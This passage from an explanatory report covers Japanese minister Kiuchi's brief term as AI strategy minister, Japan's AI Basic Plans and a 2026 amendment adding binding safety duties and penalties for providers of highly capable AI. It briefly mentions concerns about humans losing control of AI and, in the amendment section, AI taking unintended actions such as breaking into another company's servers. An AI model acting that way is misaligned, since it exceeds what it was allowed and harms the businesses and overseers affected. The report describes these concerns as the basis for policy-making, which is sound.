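No remark by Kiuchi about people losing control of AI has turned up. In May he said in general terms that unexpected things could happen, but concluded only that ministries should apply existing rules and watch developments closely. In June he asked the AI Strategy Council what "humanity or the Japanese" should protect as AI advanced. Members could have raised control in reply, but they talked about human dignity, diversity, free speech and reliable information. His Diet answer about fully autonomous weapons concerned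 the government's intentions for its own weapons.

At the first meeting of the AI Strategic Headquarters, on 12 September 2025, Internal Affairs Minister Seiichiro Murakami raised the subject after Kiuchi explained the agenda. According to the Cabinet Office summary, Murakami said that people had pointed to military uses of AI abroad and to the problem of humans becoming unable to control it. He wanted the government to study other countries' strategies thoroughly and bring together experts to examine Japan's own. The concern had reached the cabinet, though it was not part of Kiuchi's usual list.

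### AI and economic security

Kiuchi was already wary of depending on foreign technology before he became a minister. Before the 2021 G7 summit, he joined about 70 legislators from Europe and the United States in signing a letter to their leaders. The signatories called for a tough line on China and urged the leaders not to become dependent on it for technology, including AI and 5G mobile networks. A German and an American legislator initiated the letter, so the wording may not have been Kiuchi's.

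As minister for economic security, Kiuchi drew a similar lesson from raw materials. In *The Market is not Enough*, an article for the German foundation Körber-Stiftung, he recalled that China had delayed exports of rare earths, metals needed for many electronic products, after Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese boat. China denied any connection. Kiuchi concluded that Japan had to work closely with allies and like-minded countries. In June 2025 he warned that the risks of economic liberalism now rivalled its benefits, according to Brussels Signal's *‘Economic liberalism no longer working,’ international officials warn* (2025).

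These views make it unlikely that he backed a light-touch AI law because he trusted markets. He had opposed the privatisation of the post office and wanted the state to invest in new industries. In his statement as the new AI minister, he asked for adequate budgets for AI infrastructure, trustworthy AI and Japan's own strengths in AI. He wanted the state to do a great deal for AI, mainly through spending and coordination, which fits a law that puts most of its duties on the government.

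Kiuchi said less in public about foreign AI models than other parts of the government did. The Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Followed by Japan Issues Deepfake Warning* reports that when the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in early 2025, Digital Minister Taira raised the issue of protecting users' personal information, and the government asked officials to refrain from using the company's AI. No comment by Kiuchi on DeepSeek was found, although he was responsible for economic security.

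In an October 2025 presentation, just after Kiuchi had left his post, the economy ministry warned that full dependence on foreign AI could increase Japan's "digital deficit", the amount by which the country's payments abroad for services such as cloud computing, online advertising and video exceed what it earns from them. The ministry put the deficit at 6.7 trillion yen in 2024. Since February 2024, its GENIAC programme had helped Japanese developers of foundation models, the large models on which many AI services run, to obtain computing power and data. In July 2026, Internal Affairs Minister Hayashi also named excessive dependence on foreign generative AI as a risk, according to the Cabinet Office summary of that month's Headquarters meeting.

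Kiuchi's July 2025 slides support domestic capability in milder terms. They repeat the Act's principle that Japan should keep its ability to do AI research, and call for trustworthy AI based on Japanese culture and habits. They mention chips only in a point about training students and young researchers to develop next-generation semiconductors and AI.

On 26 June 2025, Kiuchi and the German research minister, Dorothee Bär, signed a letter of intent to cooperate in fields including quantum technology, fusion power and AI-driven robotics. The letter also aimed to strengthen research security, the protection of research against theft and foreign interference, while protecting academic freedom. A month later, he presented a 100-billion-yen initiative to make Japan the most attractive country in the world for researchers, partly by inviting more of them from abroad. Recruiting more researchers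 from abroad is compatible with research security, but it gives universities more people to vet, and he did not explain in his slides how they should do it.

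## What did Kiuchi do as AI minister, and has the approach lasted?

Kiuchi was minister for AI strategy for just over seven weeks, from 1 September 2025, when the Act came fully into force, to 21 October, when Sanae Takaichi became prime minister and gave the post to Kimi Onoda. He started work on the AI Basic Plan and the guidelines. The government completed both that December and kept the approach he had presented. Eleven months later it outlined an amendment that would put binding duties, backed by penalties, on the providers of the most capable AI services.

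### Seven weeks in the post

The AI Strategic Headquarters held its first meeting on 12 September 2025. It lasted 20 minutes. Kiuchi explained the agenda and presented a rough outline of the Basic Plan, and the ministers approved the items that needed a decision without changing them, according to the Cabinet Office summary. Ishiba then told them to start drafting the plan, with Kiuchi in the lead, and gave it four aims:

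- use AI, with the government going first and changing rules in advance to make room for it
- create AI, by strengthening Japanese research and development and securing data centres, electricity and networks
- make AI more trustworthy, through investigations and guidelines under the Act and a leading part in international rule-making
- work alongside AI, by rethinking jobs, industries and institutions

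Ishiba put use first because he expected it to improve AI's performance and so lead to more development in Japan. Only the third aim is mainly about risk.

Kiuchi committed to reviewing the plan at least once a year so that Japan could stay competitive as the technology changed quickly. The Act sets no review interval. He also said the guidelines would follow the idea of human-centred AI, and he asked the other ministries for proposals.

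Most of the other ministers described what their own ministries were doing with AI. Internal Affairs Minister Murakami's remark about humans losing control of AI was an exception, and the summary records no reply. Defence Minister Gen Nakatani said that AI now decided the outcome of battles, and that his ministry was focusing on using it to detect and identify targets and support command and control. In the spring, Kiuchi had ruled out only fully autonomous lethal weapons.

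A week later Kiuchi opened the first meeting of a new expert panel. Its 16 members, several of them from the two older panels, elected Matsuo as chairman again. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, Kiuchi told them that Japan had fallen behind in using, developing and investing in AI and now had to mount a "counteroffensive". He said that people should try using AI first, and that innovation would follow.

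Kiuchi had to leave early, but first commented on what he had heard. He said strengthening the AI Safety Institute was extremely important because the public was keenly interested in AI's risks. He liked the idea of young employees teaching senior managers to use AI and learning from their experience in return. He wanted the government to approach jobs and income distribution from a "big picture" instead of improvising, borrowing the phrase from Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, who had suggested preparing for a future in which AI and robots generated about 30% of GDP by themselves. Kiuchi did not say what such preparation would involve.

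He was similarly general about money. In the statement JST translated, he called the next year "extremely critical" and asked for adequate budgets, but gave no figure.

### The inquiries into hiring tools and deepfakes

The preliminary investigations Kiuchi announced into sexual deepfakes and AI in recruitment had begun before the Headquarters existed. He did not say who was conducting them or when the findings were due.

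No published findings from either inquiry have turned up. The questions were apparently still open on 19 September, when the law professor Naoto Ikugai asked the expert panel for a broad check on whether existing rules could handle deepfakes and AI in the workplace. A week earlier, the minister for children's policy, Junko Mihara, had told the Headquarters that her office would work with other ministries on sexual deepfakes of children, but she announced no results. The inquiries show that officials could start looking into a problem quickly under the Act, but it is unknown whether they learned much or changed any company's behaviour.

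### What Onoda kept

Onoda took over economic security as well as AI strategy. Kiuchi stayed in the cabinet as minister for economic and fiscal policy, which still gave him a seat in the Headquarters. He has made no known public statements on AI law since the move, or on the amendment.

The handover changed little in the drafts. When Onoda first met the expert panel on 4 November 2025, she kept the year-end deadline and even the word "counteroffensive", according to the Cabinet Office minutes. Two members disliked the word. Yuko Harayama, who heads a Tokyo support centre for the Global Partnership on AI, thought it made Japan sound as if it was trying to catch up, and Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo feared that foreigners would misread it. Matsuo concluded that the members broadly accepted the direction of both documents, and the panel set up six working groups for the longer term.

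Onoda emphasized investment more than Kiuchi had. She described AI as a pillar of Takaichi's growth strategy and wanted public money to attract private investment. She also said the plan and guidelines had to remove people's unease about AI so that they would use it more, which had been the government's argument for the Act.

The Headquarters adopted the guidelines on 19 December 2025, and the government completed the first Basic Plan the same month. The guidelines call for voluntary action by everyone involved with AI, according to the Cabinet Office's slides from July 2026. They list ten elements of proper AI use, beginning with human-centred AI, as Kiuchi had promised. Under the guidelines, businesses should set up internal oversight of their AI, be open with the people it affects, make it safe by technical means and consider the interests of those whose data they use.

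The first plan also took up the call for a stronger AI Safety Institute. It aimed to roughly double the institute's staff, with Britain's AI Security Institute as the model. Kiuchi had supported strengthening the institute in September, but so had several panel members and Onoda, so he cannot take sole credit.

The government also kept the promise of yearly reviews. The cabinet approved a second Basic Plan on 14 July 2026, seven months after the first. It has the same four aims, in the same order, and the government intends to keep revising it every year for the time being. Much of the new material is about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and AI specialised for particular industries or for robots. The plan also introduces "AI sovereignty", meaning that Japan should be able to keep essential AI running if foreign suppliers cut the country off, while still working with friendly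 countries. It also calls for constant review of the rules, including the AI Promotion Act.

Fast revision left little time for consultation. In June 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on the draft. It asked for about a month, roughly as long as the public had to comment on the panels' interim report in 2025. The federation said it had made the same complaint about the guidelines.

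### Why the government reopened the law

A Cabinet Office working group began discussing changes to the Act on 28 October 2026. It saw a first draft on 11 November and a fuller outline a week later, which the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in detail. On 27 November, the government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill. The process took 30 days, compared with six months for the two panels behind the original Act.

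Jiji Press explained in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* that cyberattacks exploiting AI were increasing and that the government's powers under the Act looked weak. The working group cited worries that had grown since the start of 2026 about cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and serious harm from AI that behaves in unexpected ways. It also noted that California and the EU already placed duties on AI developers.

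The group's most telling reason was that some businesses had refused to cooperate with inquiries officials carried out under Article 16. The group named neither the businesses nor the inquiries, so these may or may not have been the inquiries Kiuchi announced. It is also unclear how many businesses refused. But even a few refusals weaken the argument that companies would be more open with officials if the law had no penalties.

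The working group heard from six companies on 11 November, and at least one wanted binding rules. Anthropic's Japanese arm said that voluntary efforts by AI developers were not enough. It supported clear rules and government oversight, including reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months, but only for developers of the most advanced models. Google asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a service is released, and to limit incident reports mainly to cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted protection for trade secrets and warned that companies in Japan would carry an unfair burden if the rules did not cover foreign services.

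### What the amendment would require

The duties would fall on companies whose AI is capable enough to cause a serious incident and has a certain number of users in Japan. People and companies that only use AI would face no penalties, according to a Kyodo news agency report that the Chinese portal Sina carried on 29 November. The government has yet to set the thresholds. The Japanese working group proposed no number for computing power, whereas the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training takes 10²⁵ computing operations, and California's law starts at 10²⁶.

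It did propose some limits. Specialised services with little potential for harm might be exempt. A company that builds another developer's model into its own product would probably not have the same duties as that developer. Foreign services would be covered if enough people in Japan used them, and Jiji thought the government had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

These providers would have to make their services safe. According to Kyodo, that means making the AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and preventing it from taking unintended actions, such as breaking into another company's servers. Providers would also have to report serious incidents to the government.

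If officials found a company's precautions inadequate, they would first recommend improvements. If the company ignored the recommendation, they could order it to act, and it would face a penalty only if it disobeyed the order. The working group called such penalties "indirect" because they punish a refusal to report or obey rather than the way a company develops or uses AI. A provider with poor safeguards would therefore break its legal duty but could avoid punishment by fixing them when told to.

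The size of the penalties is less certain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses and up to a year in prison for individuals. It also reports that officials could inspect companies' premises, publicly name those that did not comply and punish false reports, and that the AI Safety Institute would assess whether safeguards were adequate. Neither Jiji nor Kyodo mentions an amount, a prison term or inspections, so these details should be treated as provisional.

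A maximum fine of 100 million yen, if that figure is right, would be low by international standards. The comparable limit in California is $1 million, and the EU's is many times higher. A large developer could easily afford the Japanese fine and would probably care more about a public order from the government or the prison terms, although the prison terms would be hard to enforce against managers who live abroad.

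The government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet. Jiji gives no date, but Faisal expects the bill in the ordinary session of 2027, which should open in January. The original bill took three months to pass, so the amendment could become law by mid-2027 if it moves as quickly.

### What would change and what would stay

| | Act of 2025 | Amendment as outlined |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Voluntary guidelines for everyone | A legal duty for providers of highly capable services |
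| Information | Officials ask, and businesses "must cooperate" | Those providers must report serious incidents and answer official requests |
| Official powers | Guidance, advice and publicity | Recommendations followed by binding orders |
| Penalties | None | For failing to report or disobeying an order |

The 2025 design would remain for most companies. The working group wrote that regulating AI development and use as such was "not appropriate", and that there was no need to change the basic policy of promoting AI and making Japan more competitive. Existing laws and guidelines would still deal with most risks. The procedure also comes from the original Act's review clause.

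But the change is large for the few companies it covers, and it concerns dangers that were marginal in 2025. Murakami's concern about control, which was not on Kiuchi's list of risks, has become one of the main reasons for amending the law.

By contrast, the outline would change little about the two problems Kiuchi picked out. A tool that ranks job applicants unfairly is unlikely to count as a highly capable service that could cause a serious incident, and the outline is not aimed at sexual deepfakes. Both problems would still be left to other laws, the guidelines and official advice. The government is also still writing non-binding rules. Under one draft, reported in Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*, it would ask generative AI companies to disclose how they collect training data.

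The government also continues to promote AI, and plans to review more than 16,000 laws and regulations to make it easier to use (Ziegler, 2026, *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*). This pursues Ishiba's first aim on a much larger scale. On 24 November, a separate panel began discussing who should pay when an AI agent makes a mistake, such as buying something its user did not want. Current law is unclear on whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible, according to Jiji's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). The panel hopes to report as early as June 2027.
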